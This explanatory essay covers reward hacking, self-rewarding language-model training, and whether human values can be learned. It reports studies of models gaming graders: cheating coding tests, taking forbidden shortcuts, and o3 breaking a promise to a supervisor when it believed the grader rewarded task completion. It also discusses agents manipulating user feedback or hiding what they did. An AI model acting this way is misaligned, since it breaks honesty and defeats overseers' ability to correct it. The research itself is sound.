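For programming and mathematics, developers often replace raters with an automatic check, such as tests that a program must pass. Flattery has no effect on such a check, but the check covers only part of what the developer wants. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe rewards as compressed versions of human aims that give the same score to different behaviours. A valid proof and an invented one can get equal marks if the grader checks only the final answer.

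Exploiting such gaps is called reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They show that a stand-in made by leaving terms out of the true reward, or by ignoring fine distinctions between outcomes, is usually hackable.

A model can come to hack its reward routinely once it discovers how during training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model trained on coding tasks discovered how to make the grader accept incorrect programs. Under the prompt used in training, 49.8% of its responses did this. The model had learned something true about the grader, but those responses earned their reward without solving the programming problem.

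In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of small gridworlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. In one world, GPT-5-mini, which they hadn't trained on the task, took a forbidden shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, and averaged 28.09 on the visible reward but only 13.39 on the hidden score. When they trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores widened. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and settled on it before trying the safer one.

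A good hidden score doesn't prove that an agent has learned. In a test of whether an agent will let itself be switched off, the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect. It did what the designers wanted without learning anything about accepting interruption.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

In these cases the policy's behaviour came to fit the reward, but that doesn't settle what goal it has. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that a trained agent need not want reward at all. His argument rests on how a common family of training methods, called policy gradient methods, uses the reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the standard formula for the direction of each update:

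average of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x).

Here, x is a prompt, y is a response the model produced, r is the reward for that response, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gave it. The last factor, ∇ log π(y | x), is the change to the network that would make the response more likely. The reward only scales that change.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led the robot to do this, such as noticing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no habit of acting to get the button pressed, because training never strengthened one. It may even have a reason not to press the button itself, since doing so would make it care about buttons and neglect the trash.

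Turner disputes the objection that, since training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it should eventually produce agents that seek it. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, agents that seek red objects will do equally well. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim for it.

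Turner accepts that some agents could be reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A note added in 2023 restricts the essay to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. Turner also said that he had not yet tried to analyse training that starts from a pretrained language model.

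If he is right, the formal conditions for reward learning apply less directly to language models. Armstrong and colleagues assume that an agent maximises whatever reward function its process assigns to it. In RLHF, the process assigns a reward function to the reward model, but the policy may acquire different dispositions. An accurate reward model would then not by itself show that the policy had learned what people want. The philosopher de Font Reaulx notes a similar tension in theories of natural agents, where reward has to be both a simple signal for updating behaviour and something the agent tries to achieve.

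### The dispute after 2025

Language models have cheated on many coding tasks since 2025, and some people think this refutes Turner's argument. Much of the disagreement comes from the term "reward hacking". *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward, where training reinforces behaviour that nobody wanted, from task gaming, where a model cheats on a task described in its prompt. A model can do either without caring about reward. It may just have learned a habit of taking a certain kind of shortcut, as Turner's robot learned a habit of picking up trash.

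Turner's critics have two good replies. The first is that a model that works out what the grader rewards will outscore one that tries to do the task properly whenever the grader rewards something else, so prolonged training should favour the first model. The second is that language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Training could not strengthen the robot's thoughts about the button because it had none, but a language model may reason about its grader from the start. By 2024, Denison and colleagues had shown that language models can alter files that define a reward function, although Hahm and colleagues point out that those files were not used in actual training.

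Cheating alone doesn't show that a model seeks reward, because a model that cheats out of habit may behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader preferred one behaviour and the company's leadership preferred the opposite; in the other, these preferences were reversed. If each copy follows its grader's preference, the model is sensitive to what it thinks the grader rewards.

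The documents had to describe both the grader and the user, because when documents in early trials described only one, models took that party's preference as a sign of what the other wanted. A model that adopted the grader's favourite coding style might therefore have been trying to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

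This is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted, and that this dependence grew during training. The behaviour differs slightly from the one Turner defined, because a model that breaks the promise still completes the task. In a hand-picked transcript that comes closer to Turner's definition, the user asked for an odd number, a note in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Their evidence that the dependence grew comes from one training run of one family of models.

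The results therefore weaken the expectation that reward-seeking will stay marginal, but they don't show that reward is these models' ultimate goal. Nor do they undermine Turner's more basic point that training on a reward doesn't by definition produce an agent that wants it, so researchers have to find out what each model pursues.

### What a gamed reward teaches

A gamed reward still changes a policy systematically, unlike a random one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes training in which the reward doesn't indicate whether a response is correct. If the reward is unrelated to the response, the average update is zero, because the changes that would make each possible response more likely cancel when weighted by the responses' probabilities. A particular run will still alter the network because it uses a limited sample of responses, but the network learns nothing from the reward.

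When a grader consistently rewards certain wrong programs, the model being trained gets better at producing them. This counts as learning by Mitchell's definition if the grader's score is the measure of performance. It also meets De Houwer and colleagues' requirement that the change result from a regularity in the learner's environment. But if the grader would have accepted the same programs whatever the developer wanted, their success gives no information about the developer's wishes.

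The policy can learn much more than the original exploit. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat the tests. They measured how far each model's coding style followed a preference that documents attributed to the grader. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points before training and 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the models seem to have learned a general tendency to satisfy graders as well as the exploits themselves.

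It can be hard to stop a model from learning to game its reward without also stopping it from learning useful things from that reward. In the coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a stronger penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour suppressed the hacking, but the model's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of where it started, so it also learned little about programming.

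## Rewards the agent writes for itself

Developers can also have a model supply its own reward instead of using outside raters and graders. These rewards are self-specified to different degrees.

In a free choice, the agent picks its reward function with nothing to guide it, as when it writes the function in the envelope itself. A self-judging agent scores its own work, but by a standard that came from somebody else, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. An agent can also set itself practice goals, making up tasks and rewarding itself for completing them. The practice serves a further goal, as when a pianist plays scales to prepare for a sonata.

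### Choices that nothing could show to be wrong

Suppose the paper clip robot is told to make whatever it decides to make, and it decides on paper clips. Nothing the supervisor says, and nothing the robot discovers later, could show that it should have decided on pencils, so the robot has made a decision without finding anything out.

Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related point in section 258 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines keeping a diary of a sensation that comes and goes, and writing "S" on each day he has it. He can't define "S" in words, so he tries to fix its meaning by concentrating on the sensation as he writes. When he later has to decide whether a sensation is the same one, he has only his impression to go by. In that position, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and he concludes that it makes no sense to speak of "right".

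The remark only partly applies to a machine, because a machine's choice leaves a record that people can read. If the robot writes "paper clips" in a file on Monday and makes pencils on Tuesday, an engineer can open the file and point out the mistake. The engineer can use the file to check whether the robot is following the reward it chose, but not whether that was the right reward to choose.

If the robot was supposed to make what its supervisor wanted, and the supervisor wanted pencils, other people can see that it chose wrongly. Wittgenstein's remark no longer applies, because there is now a right answer. But the robot still hasn't learned anything, because it would have written "paper clips" whatever the supervisor wanted. It can start learning only when it receives somebody's verdict and that verdict can change what it writes.

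As the philosopher A. J. Ayer objected in 1954, public checks also rest on impressions, since the engineer has to trust their own eyes when reading the file. But a check is useful as long as it could disagree with what it checks. In section 265, Wittgenstein compares consulting one's own memory of a private table to checking a story by buying several copies of the same morning paper, which will agree even if the story is false. The engineer's reading of the file, by contrast, might not match what the robot is making.

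People sometimes learn from free choices. A student who chooses a career in banking on a whim may find that she hates it. She didn't choose that dislike, and it showed her the mistake. An agent that could rewrite all its standards could remove the dislike instead of learning from it.

### A model that marks its own answers

Published methods for training language models on their own judgements rarely involve a free choice. An early example comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, who used the open model Llama 2 70B:

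1. They trained it on 3,200 instructions with answers written by people, and on 1,630 examples of how to mark an answer out of five. They kept a marking example only if its scores agreed with human rankings.
2. A separate, fixed model wrote new instructions, and the trained model wrote four answers to each.
3. The trained model marked each of its own answers three times, and the researchers averaged the marks.
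4. They paired the best and worst answers, trained the model to prefer the best, and began another round with the new model.

A separate model, GPT-4, compared the self-rewarding model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The self-rewarding model won 9.94% of these comparisons before any training on its own scores, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. Its answers also became more than twice as long, which may have helped, since judges tend to rate longer answers more highly. In a small blind comparison, the researchers also preferred the later versions.

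The model's marking improved as well. Its marks matched people's ranking of two answers 65.1% of the time before it saw any marking examples, 78.7% after it saw them, and 81.7% after it trained on its own marks. It had not trained on these rankings, so it had become better at judging what people prefer. But most of the improvement came from examples filtered using people's rankings, and only three points came from the model's own marks. The researchers also wrote the marking scheme that the model applied to its own work.

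The method helped least with mathematics and logic, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that it mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution. Other researchers dropped the marking scheme and compared solutions to the same problem by their final answers.

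### Voting on the right answer

In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing the answers. The model attempts each question 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Attempts that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Training makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

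He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for the effect of one round. Let p be the share of attempts that give the majority answer. If training fully optimised the reward, the share would become

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p), where k = e^(1/β),

and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the current model. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction.

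Suppose k is 3 and each question has two possible answers. The model gives the right answer 60% of the time on one question and 40% of the time on another.

| | Right answer, when the majority is right | Right answer, when the majority is wrong | Share agreeing with the majority, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| After one round | 82% | 18% | 82% |
| After two rounds | 93% | 7% | 93% |
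| After three rounds | 98% | 2% | 98% |

The last column is also the model's average reward, and it rises in the same way whether the model is becoming more or less accurate. On a test with seven questions of the first type and three of the second, the model's accuracy would start at 54% and reach 69% after three rounds. Its accuracy would approach a limit of 70%, the share of questions on which its majority answer was right at the start.

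When the most common answer is wrong, taking more votes makes it more likely to win. With five votes, the right answer wins about 68% of the time on the first question and 32% on the second. With 65 votes, the figures are about 95% and 5%. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the two sources of error. Error from taking too few samples shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows. Error from a wrong majority doesn't shrink, and in general nobody can detect it without outside supervision, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

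A majority vote among a model's attempts is evidence of truth if its mistakes are scattered, because wrong attempts then tend to give different answers while the right answer recurs. If most of the attempts share a mistake, they don't independently confirm the answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, in that case, an outside tool can overturn a popular false answer that voting alone would have strengthened.

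### Why wrong labels can look harmless

Zuo and colleagues used voting to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model's average score over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on a test of graduate-level science fell slightly.

On AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer correctly gets 0 because it differs from a wrong label. Suppose the right answer is 7 and ten attempts give 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12 and 15. The most common answer, 3, becomes the label. The seven attempts that gave neither 3 nor 7 still get the right reward, 0, so 70% of the rewards are correct.

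That high percentage of correct rewards shows that the model's mistakes are scattered, but not that the model is getting closer to the right answer on the questions it gets wrong. In this example, both positive rewards went to a wrong answer, and the one right attempt got 0, as did the seven other wrong attempts. Training on this question would make the wrong answer, 3, more likely and the right answer, 7, less likely.

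The model's prior knowledge affected how much it improved. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on problems at each of five difficulty levels, its score rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

### Confidence as a reward

A model can also reward itself for being sure. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor that does this word by word. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Intuitor measures how far these probabilities are from being all equal, and averages this over the answer:

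self-certainty = average of KL(U ‖ p).

Here, U gives every token the same probability, p is the model's prediction, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split scores 0 and a 90%–10% split scores about 0.51, whichever token has the 90%. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely.

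Zhao and colleagues compared this with voting and with ordinary training on the true answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with each method. The table shows the percentage of right answers on two mathematics tests and one programming test.

| Test | Before training | Own majority | Own confidence | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.0 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
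| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3 | 8.6 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

In mathematics, the model did nearly as well without the true answers as with them. Only the confidence reward helped with programming. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reward encourages the model to write out reasoning it can follow itself, and that this habit is useful outside mathematics.

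*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses a still simpler self-reward, the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to its own response. A response therefore earns a higher reward the more likely the model already was to write it.

### Gains followed by collapse

The early gains often don't last. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote and roughly doubled its average score on three tests. But on a large and difficult set of training problems, its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while its reward for matching its own majority answer suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

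A policy that gives the same answer on every attempt at every question is optimal for a majority-vote reward, because every attempt agrees with the majority. The process is riggable, since the model's policy determines which answers earn reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes such collapses to a "self-consistent illusion", in which the model that produces the answers also produces the signal used to reward them.

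He et al. tested five kinds of self-reward and found that nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable settings for voting failed after about 1,000 steps. The type of failure depended on the reward. Rewarding the product of the probabilities of all the words in an answer favoured very short answers, because each extra word lowers the product. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because a phrase is easy to predict once it has appeared several times.

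Training on a small set of questions is safer. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 AIME problems. They suggest that the model soon gave the same answer each time it tried a given problem and could not earn more reward, whereas a constant supply of new problems keeps rewarding any shortcut to consistent answers. Training on the easiest third of the large set delayed the collapse, as did taking labels from a frozen copy of the original model.

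The frozen labels seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that freezing the source of the reward made matters worse. When a fixed copy of the model scored confidence, the trained model began after about 100 steps to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. This didn't happen when the scorer changed along with the model. A likely explanation is that a frozen label matches only one answer to each question, so extra text gains nothing, while a frozen scorer gives a score to any text the model produces. Frozen labels also make the process uninfluenceable, but where the original majority was wrong, training still pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

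Researchers have also tried to prevent collapse by rewarding variety. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculated how strong such a reward has to be. In a simplified model with ten possible answers and a pull towards treating them all equally, only collapsed policies are stable if the pull is below 0.1, and only spread-out ones are stable if it is above about 0.28. In between, the result depends on where the model starts. They also proved that a pull that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can't turn a wrong majority into a right one, though it can keep the right answer among the attempts, where an outside checker might find it. In their test on real mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers kept more right answers among the model's attempts but made a single attempt less likely to be right.

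### New knowledge or old

Several results suggest that self-reward mostly strengthens tendencies a model already has. He et al. trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using the model's own confidence as the reward. For 22 of them, the model only became surer of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right for two problems and from right to wrong for one.

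The results in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, are harder to explain if the content of the reward is what improves the model. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the true answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 percentage points, and majority voting raised it by 27.1. But rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and random rewards raised it by 21.4, even though they contain no information about mathematics. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to a feature of the training algorithm that limits the size of each update and in doing so favours behaviour that is already common. This model already tended to work through problems by writing computer code, which worked well for it, and training made it do so more often. Models from other families gained much less or got worse.

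The reward can still matter. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards made training collapse, while rewarding the model's confidence produced steady gains. Some of the Qwen gains could also come from test problems the model had memorised, a risk that Wang and colleagues mention. A gain on one family of models is therefore weak evidence that a self-made reward taught those models anything.

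There is also evidence that self-training can take a model beyond its starting answers. In the example with two types of question, the score could never pass 70%, but in one experiment by Zuo and colleagues, the model's average score ended more than 20 points above the score of its original majority answers. The example treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same network for all of them, so strengthening a method on one question can help with another. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model trained on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

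Drawing out what was already there can be learning. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, yet a student who works out a proof without a book has learned a theorem. By Mitchell's definition, a model whose score against the true answers rises from 54% to 69% has learned too. But the Bayesian definition doesn't count the change as learning, even on questions the model gets right, because the rise in its confidence in the majority answer from 60% to 98% was predictable.

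Unlike the answer to a sum, a supervisor's wishes can't be worked out from the question "What should I make?" If the robot guesses 64 times and adopts its most common guess, it only becomes more confident in the guess it already favored. A language model may guess well because it was trained on a great deal of text about what people want, but voting adds no information about this particular supervisor.

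### Agents that invent their own goals

The best case for counting self-written rewards as learning comes from agents that invent goals for practice. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) survey them in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. "Autotelic" comes from the Greek for "self" and "goal". In the survey's account, a goal consists of a description, such as "put the ball in the box", and a function that checks whether the agent has achieved it. An autotelic agent produces both, chooses a goal to practise, and rewards itself when the check succeeds.

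Many of these agents choose goals by learning progress, which is how fast they are improving at each one. Suppose an agent's success rate has recently risen from 20% to 50% at stacking blocks, stayed at 99% at pushing them, and stayed at zero at making them float. It will practise stacking, because that is the only goal it is improving at.

In IMAGINE, an earlier system by Colas and colleagues (2020), a simulated partner describes what the agent has just done in a room full of objects, and the agent learns which events fit which descriptions. It then recombines the words to make goals it has never heard. For example, after learning to make animals grow by bringing them food or water, it can set itself the goal of growing a plant. Plants in this world grow only with water, and as the agent practises, it brings them water more often without being told to.

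The agent wrote the goal, but the plant's response doesn't depend on what the agent wants to be true. The robot's free choice lacked this kind of check. The agent learns that plants need water and acquires the skill of growing them. It can also learn facts about its goals, such as which are possible and which are worth practising now.

The IMAGINE agent doesn't learn that growing plants is worth doing. It could have measured its progress just as accurately if it had been rewarding itself for trampling them. IMAGINE builds the agent's goals from a partner's descriptions, so a defender might argue that they aren't arbitrary. The agent does get information about what its partner talks about, but people describe many things they wouldn't want anyone to do. To infer their wishes from their descriptions, the agent would need an assumption about how the two are related.

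Language models can set themselves practice goals too. In R-Zero, one model writes problems for another to solve and gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident. The solver is rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers, so it can be trained toward a wrong answer when the majority is wrong. In Absolute Zero, the model writes programming tasks and a computer runs the solutions to check them, so the reward, unlike the solver's in R-Zero, comes from a check the model can't sway.

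### A reward that adapts to its user

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a reward that falls between one people supply and one the system makes. They expect future agents to learn mainly from measurements of the world, such as exam results, profits or heart rates, instead of from human data. No single measurement captures what a user wants, so they suggest that a neural network choose and combine several. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might build a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination in response.

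This gives two levels of optimisation. The agent maximises the current combination, and the system adjusts the combination to increase the user's satisfaction. The system works out the details of the reward, but the user's reports are meant to determine whether it is a good one. In a podcast, Silver applied the idea to the story of a machine that covers the world in paper clips. A system that responded to signs of human distress would change its reward once the paper clips began to upset people.

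Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that using an adjustable combination of signals as the reward would fail for sufficiently capable agents. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes user satisfaction, the agent could force the user to report being satisfied. Byrnes argues that adjusting the combination doesn't help if every available combination would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous.

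Silver and Sutton's feedback loop can handle the simplest of these cases. A user who sees 20,000 steps on the counter after a day in bed will complain, and the network can give steps less weight. Byrnes accepts that developers can keep correcting agents this way for some time, but he thinks it will stop working once an agent can foresee the complaint and plan around it, for instance by hiding what it has done. Silver's reply to the paper clip story works only if people can express their distress, and the system responds to it, before the agent has a reason and the means to interfere.

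Byrnes also considers agents whose learned values differ from the reward, so his conclusion doesn't depend entirely on agents wanting reward. He compares these agents to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Such an agent might resist a change to its reward even if the change made the reward easier to earn. His prediction that these agents would be callous by default is more speculative, since nobody has built one of the kind he describes. Silver said in the same podcast that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

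The adaptive reward can be a way of learning what a user wants. If the user complains of sore knees and the network stops rewarding long runs, it has responded to something it didn't write and that could have been different. If the agent instead persuades the user to ignore the pain, the network receives a good report and keeps rewarding long runs. The network might process both reports by the same rule, but only the complaint gives it information about the user's knees.

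## Whether there is a fact about human values to learn

Whether a user's knees hurt doesn't depend on the reward a network builds. What the user values is less clearly a fact of this kind. If there is no such fact, even an agent with honest feedback and a good model of people would have nothing to learn about the user's values.

### A teapot and a football match

In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong compares the question of whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars with the question of who won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England.

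Nobody has searched space carefully enough to rule out Russell's teapot, and if it fell into the sun tomorrow, nobody could ever find out whether it had existed. Most people still think the question has a definite answer, because a probe sent to the right place beforehand would have found either a teapot or nothing.

The match is different because no further investigation would settle whether Argentina properly won. Diego Maradona scored Argentina's first goal with his hand, which is against the rules, but the referee allowed it and Argentina went through to the semi-finals. We already know all the relevant facts, and the answer depends on whether "winning" means getting the official result or beating the other side within the rules.

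Armstrong thinks most proposals for learning human values are like the question about the match. Researchers usually write as if people had a true reward function, R, and their procedure, P, estimated it. But unless they can show that R exists in the way a teapot would, they have only offered P as a definition of human values.

This affects what researchers do when P gives a strange result. Those who believe in R will try to make P a better estimate of it, while those who regard P as a definition will ask whether it is a good one. For instance, if victory is defined as the official result, a team can win by a foul that the referee misses, and whether that matters depends on what the definition is for. If designers define a supervisor's wishes as whatever appears on the message line, a robot that forges a message has changed the supervisor's wishes. Armstrong says he found some of the problems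 with value learning because he concentrated on P and treated R as non-existent.

### An argument that nothing learns values

Armstrong's comparison suggests a more general argument:

1. A process can learn something only if there is a fact about it that the process doesn't create.
2. There is no such fact about human values, because any procedure for determining them defines them.
3. Therefore, no process learns human values.

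The conclusion applies whether or not the agent can manipulate the process. An agent that studied its supervisor's old diaries would be no closer to learning the supervisor's values than one that asked a leading question. Armstrong makes a weaker claim, which covers only most proposals and leaves open whether R exists.

The first premise follows from the factive sense of "learn", in which one can learn only what is true. The fact can come after the learning, as when a forecaster learns today that it will rain tomorrow. But forecasting rain doesn't make it rain, whereas a procedure that defines human values makes its own output correct.

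*Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) discusses another argument for the same conclusion, which would apply even if there were facts about values. A system learns by comparing its performance with some standard. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen because keeping the queen usually helps it win, and it will give the queen up when that wins the game. Winning is its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake. Feedback could correct that goal only against a further standard, and meeting that standard would then be the real final goal.

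Petersen's answer builds on an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI's goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The goal never changes, but the AI's beliefs about what it involves do. Petersen counts this as learning a final goal, because the AI starts with a vague idea of its goal and makes it more specific. He also considers Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*, who gives up hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. Perhaps Scrooge acquired a new final goal, or perhaps he had always wanted to be happy and discovered that hoarding was a poor way to achieve that. Petersen is willing to call it learning in either case.

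The envelope example shows that an agent with a fixed final goal can still learn what that goal requires. But the envelope has something written in it, and according to the argument from definitions, nothing comparable exists for human values.

### Moral facts

Moral realists believe that some things are good or right regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are correct, there may be a true R. Armstrong replies that thinking about R would still be misleading, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of it, and it is hard to make a procedure converge on something undefined.

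That reply is too strong. Instrument makers improved thermometers for more than a century before physicists had a satisfactory definition of temperature. This was possible partly because different thermometers roughly agreed, and the makers could investigate the disagreements. Petersen suggests a similar method for values, in which an AI looks for principles that fit many separate judgements about right and wrong, and revises whichever principles or judgements fit worst.

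Even if moral realism is true, an agent can learn moral facts from feedback only if the feedback varies with those facts, and users' clicks may not. Knowing the moral facts also wouldn't be enough for the paper clip robot to work out what its supervisor wants, since a person can want something that isn't good.

### Choosing a fact

Designers could instead pick a fact for the agent to learn, such as what the supervisor preferred at noon on 1 January. The agent can't change those preferences afterwards, and it can be wrong about them, so it can learn them. Similarly, anyone who defines winning by the official record can look up who won in 1986.

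Armstrong could accept all of this. The agent has learned what the supervisor preferred on 1 January, but the designers decided that those preferences would count as the supervisor's values. The supervisor might have had different preferences on another date, and nothing the agent observes can show that the designers should have chosen that date instead.

A badly chosen date can cause harm even if the agent learns the preferences perfectly. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. An assistant that correctly learns and serves his initial preferences will turn him into a poet and keep him writing, even though once he is a poet he hates it and rates every further step at −10.

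### Vague facts

The supervisor may well want paper clips before any robot asks, and this seems to be an ordinary psychological fact. The second premise looks implausible if it means there are no such facts, but more plausible if it means people's wants aren't precise enough to determine a complete reward function.

Petersen discusses a frog that snaps at a small metal ball flying past. The frog may have taken the ball for a fly, for food, or just for a small dark moving thing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts there is an exact answer. But if the frog snapped only at things that were also warm, "small dark moving thing" would no longer be an adequate description. So what a creature has in mind can be indefinite and still exclude many possibilities.

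Human preferences may be indefinite in a similar way. Petersen imagines how the decision theorist Howard Raiffa might have compared his job at Columbia University with an offer from Harvard. Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, while Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. If all three count equally, Columbia wins by 20 to 19. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61, and with weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61.

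If nothing about Raiffa determines the weights, there is no fact about which job he values more. Petersen thinks there probably is one, because people agonise over such choices as if one option would really be better for them. This is weak evidence, since football fans also argue about who really won in 1986. But even if there is nothing to learn about Harvard and Columbia, a third job that scored 4, 5 and 3 would be worse than both whatever positive weights Raiffa used, and an agent could learn that he shouldn't take it.

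Armstrong and Mindermann showed that every reward function is compatible with everything a person does. This limits what an observer can infer from behaviour, but it doesn't rule out a fact about the person's values, because a fact can exist even if nobody can discover it, as the example of the teapot that falls into the sun shows. Their result leaves open whether anything besides behaviour, such as the way a person's brain reaches decisions, would make one description of their preferences more accurate than another.

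There are probably some facts about what people want, then, but not enough to settle every choice an agent might face. The second premise is too strong as stated, although designers still have to decide which of these facts count and what the agent should do when they don't settle a choice.

A question may also create the preference it asks about. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often form their preferences on the spot. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences can also depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. In such cases, the answer to even a neutral question may not reflect a preference the person already had.

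### Bob and the conspiracy videos

An agent can also change preferences that a person already had. To study this, Carroll and colleagues extend the usual model of reinforcement learning, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and one reward function. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process adds the person's state of mind, θ, which includes anything that affects how they judge the agent's actions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the situation.

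One way to evaluate the agent is to let the person judge each step as they feel at the time. The agent then maximises

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ),

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, and θₜ is the person's state of mind at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward.

Their main example is Bob, who is a conspiracy theorist only while a system keeps showing him conspiracy videos. In his natural state, he gives −100 to a step with a video and 10 to a step without one. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives 100 to a step with a video and −100 to a step without one.

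The first video scores −100 because Bob judges it in his natural state. He is a conspiracy theorist when he judges the later videos, so each of those scores +100. The table compares the totals.

| Number of steps | Never show him videos | Always show him videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

An agent that maximises real-time reward will always show Bob the videos if it plans more than two steps ahead. Bob sincerely likes the later videos, so the agent doesn't have to misread or tamper with his feedback.

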